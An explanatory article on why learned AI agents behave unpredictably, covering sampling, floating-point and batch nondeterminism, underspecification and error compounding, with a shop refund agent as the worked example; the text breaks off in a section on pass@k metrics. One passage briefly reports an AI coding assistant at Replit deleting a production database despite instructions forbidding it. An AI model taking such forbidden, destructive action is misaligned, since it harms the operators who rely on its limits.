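# Why the behaviour of learned AI agents varies, and why operators cannot fully specify what an agent has learned

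## What a learned agent is, and four reasons its behaviour is hard to predict

An AI agent is a software system in which a learned model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task is finished or something stops it. In most current agents, the model is a large language model, a program trained on examples to continue text. Companies use these agents to write software, search the web and answer customers. Because an agent acts, its mistakes can include mistaken payments and deleted files as well as incorrect text.

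People who deploy agents often cannot predict what an agent will do. Two identical requests may lead to different actions, and nobody, including the company that trained the model, can give a complete list of the rules behind the agent's behaviour. This difficulty has several separate causes. They are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one often does not fix the others.

### How a language-model agent works

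A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, such as common words, parts of rarer words and punctuation marks. For any sequence, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Simon Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the example "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". As made-up numbers, "mat" might have a probability of 0.9 and "sofa" 0.04, with thousands of other tokens sharing the remainder. Software on the server picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating the process for each token in the reply.

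The model computes p_θ(x_{n+1} | x_1, …, x_n), the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. Here θ stands for the weights, the numbers that determine how the model maps input to output. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it.

A model is a network of simple units in layers. Its weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and training sets them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, training algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes. Developers first train the model this way on billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months. They then refine it, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct.

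A model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when combined with a scaffold (also called a harness), which is ordinary software that supplies instructions, tools and memory and carries out actions. The scaffold gives the model a text description of the available tools and how to request one. When the model outputs a request in the right format, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the text. In a separate note, Willison reproduces a diagram of this loop. A call to the model leads to an action on the environment, feedback from that action leads to another call, and one exit leads to "stop".

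The example from here on is an online shop whose agent answers customers and may issue refunds. The shop gives the agent a written policy: confirm the customer's identity, refund purchases up to 30 days after delivery, and pass any refund above $500 to a human supervisor. The scaffold offers tools for looking up an order, paying a refund and calling the supervisor. A customer asks for a refund on order 12345. The scaffold joins the policy, the tool descriptions and the message into one text, and the model outputs a request to look up the order. The database returns a record of an $80 pair of headphones delivered 27 days ago. The model then outputs a question to confirm the customer's identity. Once the answer matches the record, the model outputs a request to pay $80, and the scaffold sends the money. The full sequence of outputs, actions and results is called a trajectory.

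The set-up resembles τ-bench, a standard test in which agents use a database and tools to serve simulated customers under a written policy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on τ-bench's airline tasks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common of the rule violations it checked for.

### Written rules and learned ones

Before language models, the shop would have had a programmer write the refund rule. The code would include a line that issues a refund if the identity check succeeded, the order was delivered within the last 30 days, and the amount is at most $500. Anyone who reads code can work out from that line what happens on day 31 without running the program. Large programs also surprise their owners, but a programmer can find the rule responsible in the code and change it.

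The refund agent's scaffold is a program of this sort, but the model inside it is not. Whatever rule the model applies to refunds is implicit in billions of weights, and no single weight stands for "30 days". In VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, Joshua Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, says that inside the model there is "just a bunch of numbers". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that models learn their own strategies during training, and that these strategies are "inscrutable" to the developers. Researchers can trace parts of the computation but are far from being able to read all of it.

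The agent receives the shop's written policy in plain English with every request, but nothing in the system executes it as rules. The policy enters the model as text, and its effect on the next token depends on the weights, like the effect of any other text. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case at Replit, a coding platform company, whose AI assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this.

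### Developer and operator

Two organisations usually stand behind an agent. The developer trains the model. The operator deploys the agent for a purpose, generally on a model that somebody else trained, as when one company builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's system. (OpenAI's documents use "developer" for the customer who builds on its models, so the word needs care.) Where the model runs on the developer's servers, the division looks roughly like this:

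| | Developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and methods | Chooses and can examine them | Sees what the developer publishes |
| Weights | Holds them and can retrain the model | Can neither see nor change them |
| Servers and settings | Controls them | Can change the settings on offer |
| Instructions, tools and permissions | Sees the text that reaches the model | Writes and can change them |
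| Orders, payments and complaints | Sees only what passes through the model | Holds the full records |

Operators can have few settings to adjust. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, to zero for every model, but reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did not offer that setting. Public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed, safeguarded and evaluated is also limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An operator that downloads an open-weight model gets the weights and control of the servers, but not necessarily the training data, and neither the operator nor the developer has a readable account of what the weights do.

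Responsibility is not divided in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's actual policy ruled out. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and ordered the airline to pay damages. Unlike that chatbot, which only gave advice, the shop's agent can send money.

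### Four reasons

Running the model introduces randomness. Suppose the next token in the refund conversation will begin either an approval or a refusal, and the model gives these probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The server software picks one at random using those probabilities. Over five runs with the same customer, order and policy, the shop could easily see three approvals and two refusals. Rabanser and colleagues use this same split to illustrate how an inconsistent agent treats customers in identical circumstances. Rounding in the server's arithmetic can add variation even when the software always takes the most probable token.

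An agent's behaviour is also hard to predict because it is sensitive to small differences in input and to changes in the system that serves the model. One customer writes "I would like to return order 12345" and another writes "refund pls, 12345". The requests mean the same thing, but the model receives different sequences of tokens and may assign different probabilities to approval. The input also includes whatever the tools return. If an update to the shop's database changes 2025-01-15 to Jan 15, 2025, the agent may miscount the 30 days. The developer may also replace the model or alter the server software, so that the agent's decisions change even though the shop has changed nothing.

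Training does not fully determine what the model learns. In the developer's examples of refund requests, the customers inside the time limit might be the only polite ones. A model that learned to respond to the date and one that learned to respond to the tone would then do equally well on those examples and on any test with the same pattern. But they would give different answers to a rude customer who asked on day 10, within the time limit. Researchers call this underspecification. The shop cannot tell from the test score which of the two models it bought.

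Even with one frozen model, no randomness and perfectly uniform inputs, the shop would still lack a readable specification, a document from which to work out what the agent will do with a gift returned by someone who never bought it. Developers do publish documents that resemble one. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's specification as an attempt to make intended behaviour explicit, but the *Model Spec* (2025) says that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect it. In OpenAI's compliance tests, reported on its alignment blog, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The shop can use such a document to learn what the developer is aiming at, but not to determine what a particular model will do with a particular request.

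Governments have begun to warn operators that agents' behaviour is hard to predict. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance that it had written with another US agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In this guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the six agencies warn that "Even when prompts appear identical, agents may generate different actions". They name three causes: random behaviour of the model, variations in the context window (the whole text that the model receives) and changing inputs from the environment. The last two are forms of sensitivity to inputs. Two requests that look the same to a customer can reach the model inside different texts. The agencies treat opaque decisions, and behaviour that a system's creators did not foresee, as further risks.

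### Determinism and predictability

It is tempting to treat the whole problem as one of randomness, and to expect that an agent which always did the same thing would be an agent one could predict. These are different properties. A system is deterministic if the same input, in the same state, always produces the same output. It is predictable if someone can say beforehand, accurately enough to be useful, what it will do. Determinism is a fact about the system alone, whereas predictability depends also on what the observer knows. (Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, for whether an agent's stated confidence indicates when it will fail.)

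If the refund agent had no randomness, the same message with the same records behind it would always produce the same outcome. After trying 1,000 messages, the shop would know those outcomes for certain. Message 1,001, with new wording and an odd order history, would also have a fixed outcome, but nobody would know it until the agent ran. Repeatability would let engineers reproduce and study a bad decision after it happened, but would not help them foresee its first occurrence.

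A random process, on the other hand, can be quite predictable in aggregate. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 2% of refund requests, independently of one another, and the shop receives 10,000 requests a month. The shop cannot predict which customers will wrongly receive money, but it should expect about 200 wrong refunds a month, with a standard deviation of 14, so almost every month will fall between 160 and 240. At $80 each, these refunds would cost about $16,000 a month, which the shop can budget for or decide not to accept.

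Whether fixed or random failures are preferable depends on what the operator can do about them. Rabanser and colleagues compare two agents that both succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks; the other has a 60% chance on every task. Their measure of outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. The agent with fixed failures scores 1, and the agent with random failures scores 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues prefer fixed failures, because an operator can find the bad tasks and guard against them. That is right when the bad tasks share a recognisable feature, such as foreign addresses. If they have no visible pattern, a new request is as uncertain with one agent as with the other, and random failures even have an advantage, because repeated runs can correct them, while fixed failures recur on every run. The shop could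 run the agent with random failures five times before paying and take the majority decision, which would be correct about 68% of the time if the runs were independent.

Rabanser and colleagues concede that the comparison would be pointless for an agent that never made a mistake, but they found no sign that such an agent is close. Across models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which they scored from consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the quality of the agent's confidence estimates.

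The budget for wrong refunds also depends on assumptions that may not hold for an agent. Classical reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Calculating it requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions, and Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents currently lack all three. In the shop, it is unclear whether a correct refund without an identity check counts as a failure, and the mix of requests changes after Christmas. The errors also may not stay independent. Once a customer posts online a phrase that gets refunds approved, hundreds of others can copy it, and the shop can no longer use the 2% it measured in November to predict January's errors.

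## Random sampling and rounding errors when a model runs

### From scores to a token

At each step a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Scores can be any number, positive or negative. The server software turns them into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and T is the temperature. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. Adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter.

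The refund agent's 60–40 choice between approval and refusal could come from scores of 2.405 and 2.000, if all other tokens score low enough to ignore. At a temperature of 1, approval is then exp(0.405) = 1.5 times as likely as refusal. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap between the scores, which raises the probability of approval from 0.60 to 0.69. A temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.98, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.55.

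To sample a token, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. If approval has a probability of 0.6 and refusal 0.4, a draw below 0.6 produces the approval and any other draw produces the refusal. Some services also let the customer remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. The random numbers come from a formula that generates the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed, so fixing the seed makes the draws repeatable.

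At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score. This method, called greedy decoding, involves no chance, so one would expect identical requests to get identical replies.

Models often give different replies to the same request, even at temperature zero. In September 2025, Horace He described a test of this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open-weight model at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Greedy decoding always picks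 the token with the highest score, so the replies can differ only if the scores differ from run to run.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store fractional numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the consequences with a format of three decimal digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the format can only hold 1250, so the last 3.4 is lost. Because rounding follows every addition, the order of the additions can change the total. On an ordinary computer:

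(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

The number 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 1e20. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. When the lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

Language models usually run in a coarser 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 changes the result. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1 after rounding, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1 again.

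If the scores for approval and refusal were both sums of this sort, the order of addition could decide the refund:

| | Numbers to add | Exact total | Left to right in BF16 | Right to left in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.0016, 0.0027, 1.0 | 1.0043 | 1.0078 | 1 |
| Refuse | 1.0, 0.0021, 0.0020 | 1.0041 | 1 | 1.0078 |

Under greedy decoding, the agent approves the refund if the sum runs from left to right and refuses it if the sum runs from right to left. At a temperature of 1, changing the order would only lower the chance of approval from 50.2% to 49.8%. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but it also lets a tiny difference in scores decide the outcome.

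Real scores come out of many layers of sums with thousands of terms each. Chips often keep running totals at higher precision before rounding, but rounding can still change which word scores highest. Yuan and colleagues show two replies by one model to the same question at the word where they diverge. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

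### Batch size, not thread timing

The order of addition can change even when the same program runs on the same chip. The usual explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most models, does thousands of calculations in parallel and adds the results in the order they finish, which can vary between runs. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, attributing the order to thread scheduling.

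Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is wrong for language models. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU with the same data, and the results were identical to the last bit. Some GPU operations do add numbers in order of arrival, but computing the next token's scores from a text normally uses none of them.

The variation comes from the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to make full use of the chip. Kernels, the programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, split a sum differently depending on how much work there is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two processors and a request that needs the sum of a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, one processor computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the chip then combines the two results. If four requests arrive together, there is enough work for each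 processor to handle whole requests, so one processor computes the entire sum as ((a + b) + c) + d.

The number of other customers' requests affects the order in which the chip adds the shop's numbers, and therefore how the sums are rounded, although no content passes from those requests to the shop's. The server as a whole is deterministic, in that the same set of requests would give exactly the same results, but each customer sees only its own request and cannot control the others. Thinking Machines Lab expects the effect on other kinds of chip too, not just GPUs.

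A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on which other requests the chip computes with it. The lab wrote batch-invariant kernels for the three operations that involve long sums: matrix multiplication, normalisation and attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones). When the lab repeated the Feynman test with these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. The change affected only how the kernels organise their sums, so this is good evidence that varying batches had produced the 80 versions.

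Moving to another type of chip has an even larger effect, because the software selects different kernels for each type and the chips' arithmetic differs in undocumented ways. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on four sets of questions at temperature zero, using three types of NVIDIA GPU. Depending on the model and question set, 31–100% of questions produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types. On a single type, changes in the batches altered 6–25% of the texts in ten of the twelve combinations of model and question set, and none in the other two. Customers of a provider with mixed hardware may see both effects.

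### How often rounding changes a reply

Rounding can change a greedy choice only where the two best tokens are almost tied. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the top two scores at 2.6 million positions. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of them, which means a split closer than 52.5% to 47.5% if only those two tokens are compared. Changing the type of chip shifted the gap by a median of 0.063 when the model ran in BF16.

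These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a shift changes a reply. For small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below x is about ρx, where ρ lies between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. A shift changes the choice only if it narrows the gap, which it does half the time, and is larger than the gap. With ρ = 0.1 and a shift of 0.063, the chance of a change is ½ × 0.1 × 0.063, or about 0.3% per token. The chance that a reply of L tokens changes is 1 − (1 − 0.003)^L, which is roughly 6% for 20 tokens, 60% for 300 and 95% for 1,000. Cooper and colleagues' predictions by this method were typically one and a half times the measured rate, so the true figures are probably lower. The shop's short request to look up an order is much less likely to change than a long stretch of written reasoning.

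Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much each token's probability changed across repeated runs. They ran ten exam questions 50 times each, in batches with other questions, on four open-weight models and four types of chip. Probabilities near 0 or 1 changed negligibly, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 changed substantially. This pattern held for all the models, including versions of one model that ranged from 270 million to 12 billion weights.

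Softmax explains this pattern. Fu and colleagues found that the scores moved by similar amounts everywhere, but a small change δ in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. With δ = 0.063, a probability of 0.5 moves by 1.6 percentage points and one of 0.99 by only 0.06. The factor p(1 − p) declines gradually as p moves away from 0.5, so the sensitive range has no sharp boundary. The paper's abstract puts it at 0.1 to 0.9.

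Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding also substantially affects text when the temperature is above zero, which seems overstated for an agent that samples in the ordinary way. Shifting a probability by 1.6 percentage points changes the outcome of about one draw in 60, whereas two independent draws between options with probabilities of 60% and 40% disagree 48% of the time.

Rounding can still be a serious nuisance for anyone who compares models at temperature zero. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under twelve set-ups that differed in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one reasoning model in BF16, accuracy on a set of 30 mathematics competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or about three problems, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. On a set of 500 problems, more than 90% of the same model's answers diverged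 at some token, but this usually did not change the score, and the standard deviation was 1 point.

### Fixes and their costs

The most direct remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels throughout. vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models, both offer them. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's batch-invariant mode works on recent NVIDIA GPUs and on some AMD and Intel chips. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that, in 50 trials of a test in which requests shared part of their text, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while its deterministic mode always produced one.

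SGLang's mode also covers sampling. It adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, which is mathematically equivalent to drawing from the softmax probabilities. The software computes the noise from a seed supplied with the request, so the same input and seed give the same token at any temperature.

The price is speed. A kernel that must add in the same order for every batch cannot choose the fastest method for the batch at hand. Estimates of the loss vary with the software, the model and the workload. Among those who measured it are Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, and Zhao and colleagues, who each propose a cheaper method:

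| Measured by | Software | Workload | Cost of batch invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM with the lab's kernels | 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens | 26 seconds became 55, or 42 with better attention code |
| LMSYS | SGLang | 256 requests at three lengths | 34% more time on average with the two faster attention options |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang | 4,096 requests in each of eight workloads | 24–36% fewer tokens per second |
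| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM | Three large models, 300 requests per workload | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second |

This slowdown affects every request in the batch, including those that do not need repeatable output. When Gond and colleagues combined one request that needed repeatable output with ten that did not, the batch ran at 415 tokens per second, compared with 931 for eleven ordinary requests.

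LLM-42 generates tokens at normal speed and checks them afterwards. After every few dozen, the server recomputes the latest tokens in a group of fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same. If the recomputed tokens match, the server releases them. If not, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, adds the recomputed token that follows, and resumes from there. Checking takes little time because the chip can process existing tokens in parallel, and in one test more than half of the requests never needed a correction. When only one request in eleven was checked, the system generated 911 tokens per second, almost the full rate. An operator could check refund decisions and leave small talk unchecked.

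Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and hold the batch size constant. Most kernels treat every position in a batch of a given size alike, so a request's result doesn't change if the batch size stays fixed. Their system, CoRun, processes each new prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches of 256, filling unused places with dummy entries. It produced 15–324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But when only one request was active, CoRun was slower than that mode if the batch was padded beyond 64 places. It therefore suits large overnight test runs better than a customer chat at a quiet hour. The paper includes a proof that other requests cannot affect the output if the hardware and software stay fixed. The accompanying test was small, with 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per reply.

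Higher precision reduces rounding errors but doesn't fix the order of calculation. Yuan and colleagues report that full 32-bit arithmetic doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation, which takes a third less memory than full 32-bit arithmetic. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, LayerCast cut the share of problems that differed between chips to about 0.5% or less. No level of precision can guarantee zero differences, because near-ties occur at every scale, and ten times more precision only makes flips ten times rarer.

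Cooper and colleagues therefore use 32-bit arithmetic and add numbers in the same order on every type of chip. This removed the differences between chips in eleven of their twelve combinations. In the twelfth, one tied token still differed because attention continued to use a standard kernel. Their method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, but they tested output only on small models that fit on one GPU.

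### What customers can set

An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can use any of these methods. A customer of a hosted model can change only the settings that the provider offers, and Anthropic has been reducing them. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Release Notes* stated that customers of Claude Opus 4.1 could set temperature or top-p but not both. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as removed for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates Opus 4.7 to April 2026.

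If a customer sends a temperature anyway, the result depends on the service used to reach the model. OpenRouter warns that the request will succeed but the setting will have no effect. A user who reached Opus 4.7 through Amazon's cloud instead reported getting the error "temperature is deprecated for this model", in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor. An operator that set its agent's temperature to zero in 2025 and later moved to a newer model may therefore be sampling at random without knowing it.

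To see how much the replies vary, the shop can send the same request 50 times and count the different replies, which costs little. It should do this at both a busy hour and a quiet one, because load affects how the provider batches requests.

### What repeatable runs are good for

When a customer complains about a refusal, the shop's log shows what the agent did. If an engineer can also replay the run exactly, she can remove one sentence of the policy, run the case again and see whether the decision changes. If the result can vary even when nothing is changed, a single different result proves little, and she has to run both versions many times and compare how often each leads to a refusal. In tests before an update, repeatable output likewise lets engineers tell a real change in behaviour from numerical noise. Cooper and colleagues add that firms in finance, healthcare and law must be able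 to reproduce a model's exact response for an audit.

Replaying a run requires the complete input, the seed, and the same model, software and type of chip. The input can include text that nobody at the shop wrote. One model in the tests by Cooper and colleagues came with a template that inserted the current date into the instructions. When test runs spanned two days, the inputs differed, and on up to 38% of problems the date change caused differences that looked like hardware effects.

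Exact repetition is also useful in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its outputs. One program generates the outputs and another updates the weights, and the method relies on both computing the same probabilities. When Thinking Machines Lab let the probabilities differ slightly without correcting for it, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when the two matched bit for bit, and also when the lab applied a standard statistical correction instead. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, exact matching made training 2.4 times slower. LMSYS recommends its own deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

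Making a model's runs repeatable does not improve its answers. When Cooper and colleagues replaced LayerCast's variable order of addition with their fixed one, one model's scores on two sets of mathematics problems did not change, and another's changed by one or two problems per set. An agent that miscounts the 30 days will make the same mistake on every replay.

Repeatability can also hide how close a decision was. In the worked example, the agent approves the refund every time if the numbers are always added from left to right, just as it would almost every time if approval had a probability of 99.9%. But the probability was only 50.2%, and a slightly different message might change the decision. The shop can detect such cases if its provider reports token probabilities. Otherwise it has to sample the same request several times and check whether the answers agree.

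## How small differences grow over a run of many steps

A language model computes the probabilities for each token from the text so far, including its own earlier output, so once one token differs between two runs, all later probabilities are based on different texts. In a chatbot, this often produces two wordings of the same answer, but in an agent, a different word can also lead to a different action. The scaffold then adds a different result to the text, and every later choice depends on it.

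Suppose the refund agent begins one run with "Let me look up the order" and another with "Let me look up the customer". In the first run, the database returns the $80 headphones, delivered 27 days ago. In the second, it returns the customer's whole history, which includes the same order and two other refunds from the past month. The shop's policy has no rule about earlier refunds, but they are now part of the text, and the model may be more likely to call the supervisor. A one-word difference in the first step can therefore determine whether the customer gets the money at once or waits for a human.

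*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a coding agent that had to add a small feature to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. At temperature zero, the runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file whose location the model had assumed, while the second searched a whole directory. The first found the right file but inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second examined more of the surrounding code and solved the task. The example shows how a small difference in phrasing can change what an agent reads. One pair of runs cannot prove that the narrow search caused the failure, since another run with the same search might have succeeded.

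### Differences that start outside the model

Two runs can also diverge because something outside the model has changed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats an agent as a system of data, software, tools, memory and people, and describes how failures arise within and between these parts.

Live information is the simplest case. The refund agent may find "out for delivery" on a courier's website at noon and "delivered" an hour later. Search results, prices and stock levels change in the same way.

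Tools also vary in speed and sometimes fail. If the order database takes too long to answer, the model receives an error message instead of the record. It may then repeat the request, ask the customer for the details or hand over the case. When Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made tools fail with a probability of 20%, most of the models they tested kept nearly all of their accuracy, but an agent that recovers from a fault still takes different steps than it would have taken without one.

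Some agents store notes between conversations. If the first run saves a note that this customer has complained before, the second run starts with that note in its text. The first run may also have already paid the refund. To repeat the first run exactly, the shop would have to restore both the agent's notes and the order database to their earlier state.

In a long run, the text can outgrow what the model can read at once. The scaffold may then replace the older part with a summary, which the model usually writes itself. If one run's summary keeps the delivery date and another's omits it, the two runs continue with different facts. Bjarnason and colleagues used scaffolds that always kept the full text, so their results do not include variation from summaries.

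When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. Pan and colleagues describe how a chain of agents can lose important details as each summarises the work of the one before, and how agents that all exchange messages can reinforce a shared mistake. A deterministic model would always write the same summary given the same text, but its runs could still diverge if a website, a tool's response or a stored note changed.

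### One hundred steps at 99%

Long runs rarely repeat exactly because each step adds another chance to diverge. Suppose two runs have a 99% chance of taking the same action at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance that the runs agree at all n steps is 0.99^n, which is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500.

The 37% is only a rough guide because an agent's steps are not independent. In the calculation, a disagreement at step 5 does not change the chance of agreement at step 6, so two 100-step runs would differ at one step on average. With a real agent, the two runs contain different results after a disagreement at step 5, so they are likely to keep disagreeing and may differ at most of the remaining 95 steps.

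The 99% figure is also an average, and agreement can vary widely between steps. The next step after a refund request is almost always to look up the order, but the choice between paying and calling the supervisor may be close. If 98 steps always agree and two agree half the time, the average is still 99%, but only 25% of pairs of runs are identical. Any uneven spread with the same average gives less than 37%.

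Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. If half of the requests are so routine that the runs agree at every step, and the other half have 98% agreement per step, the average is again 99%. But 57% of pairs of runs are identical, because the disagreements are concentrated in the difficult requests.

Assuming that errors are independent can make a system of several agents look safer than it is. Suppose one agent handles refunds and a second checks its decisions, and each wrongly approves 10% of fraudulent claims. If their errors are independent, the chance that both approve a fraudulent claim is 1%. If the same claims mislead both agents, the chance could be as high as 10%. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence of conditional independence, and cite experiments in which agents with the same underlying model often failed together.

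However, the shop does not need every run to take identical actions. The run that looked up the order and the run that looked up the customer may both end with an $80 refund, because shared facts, such as the delivery date, can lead them to the same result. The shop therefore cannot use the arithmetic to work out how often outcomes will differ, and has to find out by experiment.

### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

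The largest experiment described here is by Bjarnason and colleagues. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that users had reported in open-source software. The agent edits the code, and automated tests then check whether the change works. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and ran each pair at the model's recommended temperature and at zero. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories containing 1.88 million tool calls.

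The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation across the ten runs:

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
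| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Researchers often publish the score from a single run. In this experiment, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature zero scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. If a company tests its new agent once and reports an improvement of two or three points, the difference may be luck.

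More runs reduce this problem. To detect a true difference of Δ points between two agents whose scores have a standard deviation of σ, the number of runs needed for each agent is about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With σ = 1.5, detecting a difference of two points requires 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of one point requires 36.

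Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. In all six pairs the standard deviation was at least as large as at the recommended temperature. With only ten runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter, so this is weak evidence that temperature zero increases variation. Temperature zero can also lower the success rate. DeepSWE-preview lost more than a third of its successes in both scaffolds, whereas Devstral-2 performed about the same at either setting. An operator who chooses temperature zero for consistency should check its effect on the success rate.

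Runs separated early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the first difference typically came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B in the same scaffold, the figures were 9 and 32. For both models, this is within about the first 1% of a trajectory. Bjarnason and colleagues infer that variation increases with task length. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly by comparing outcomes on short and long tasks. The first different token also marks only where two texts separate, and the agent may not act differently until much later.

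### Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe what happens when an agent repeats a task. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If the agent has attempted each of N tasks m times, and succeeded c_i times on task i, the estimates are:

pass@k = (1/N) Σ_i [1 − C(m − c_i, k) / C(m, k)]

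pass^k = (1/N) Σ_i [C(c_i, k) / C(m, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, or zero if b is larger than a. Suppose the refund agent handles one test case correctly in 6 of 10 runs. These runs form 45 pairs. Both runs are correct in 15 pairs, so pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%. Both are wrong in 6 pairs, so at least one is correct in the other 39, and pass@2 is 39/45, or 87%. When k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate, 60%.

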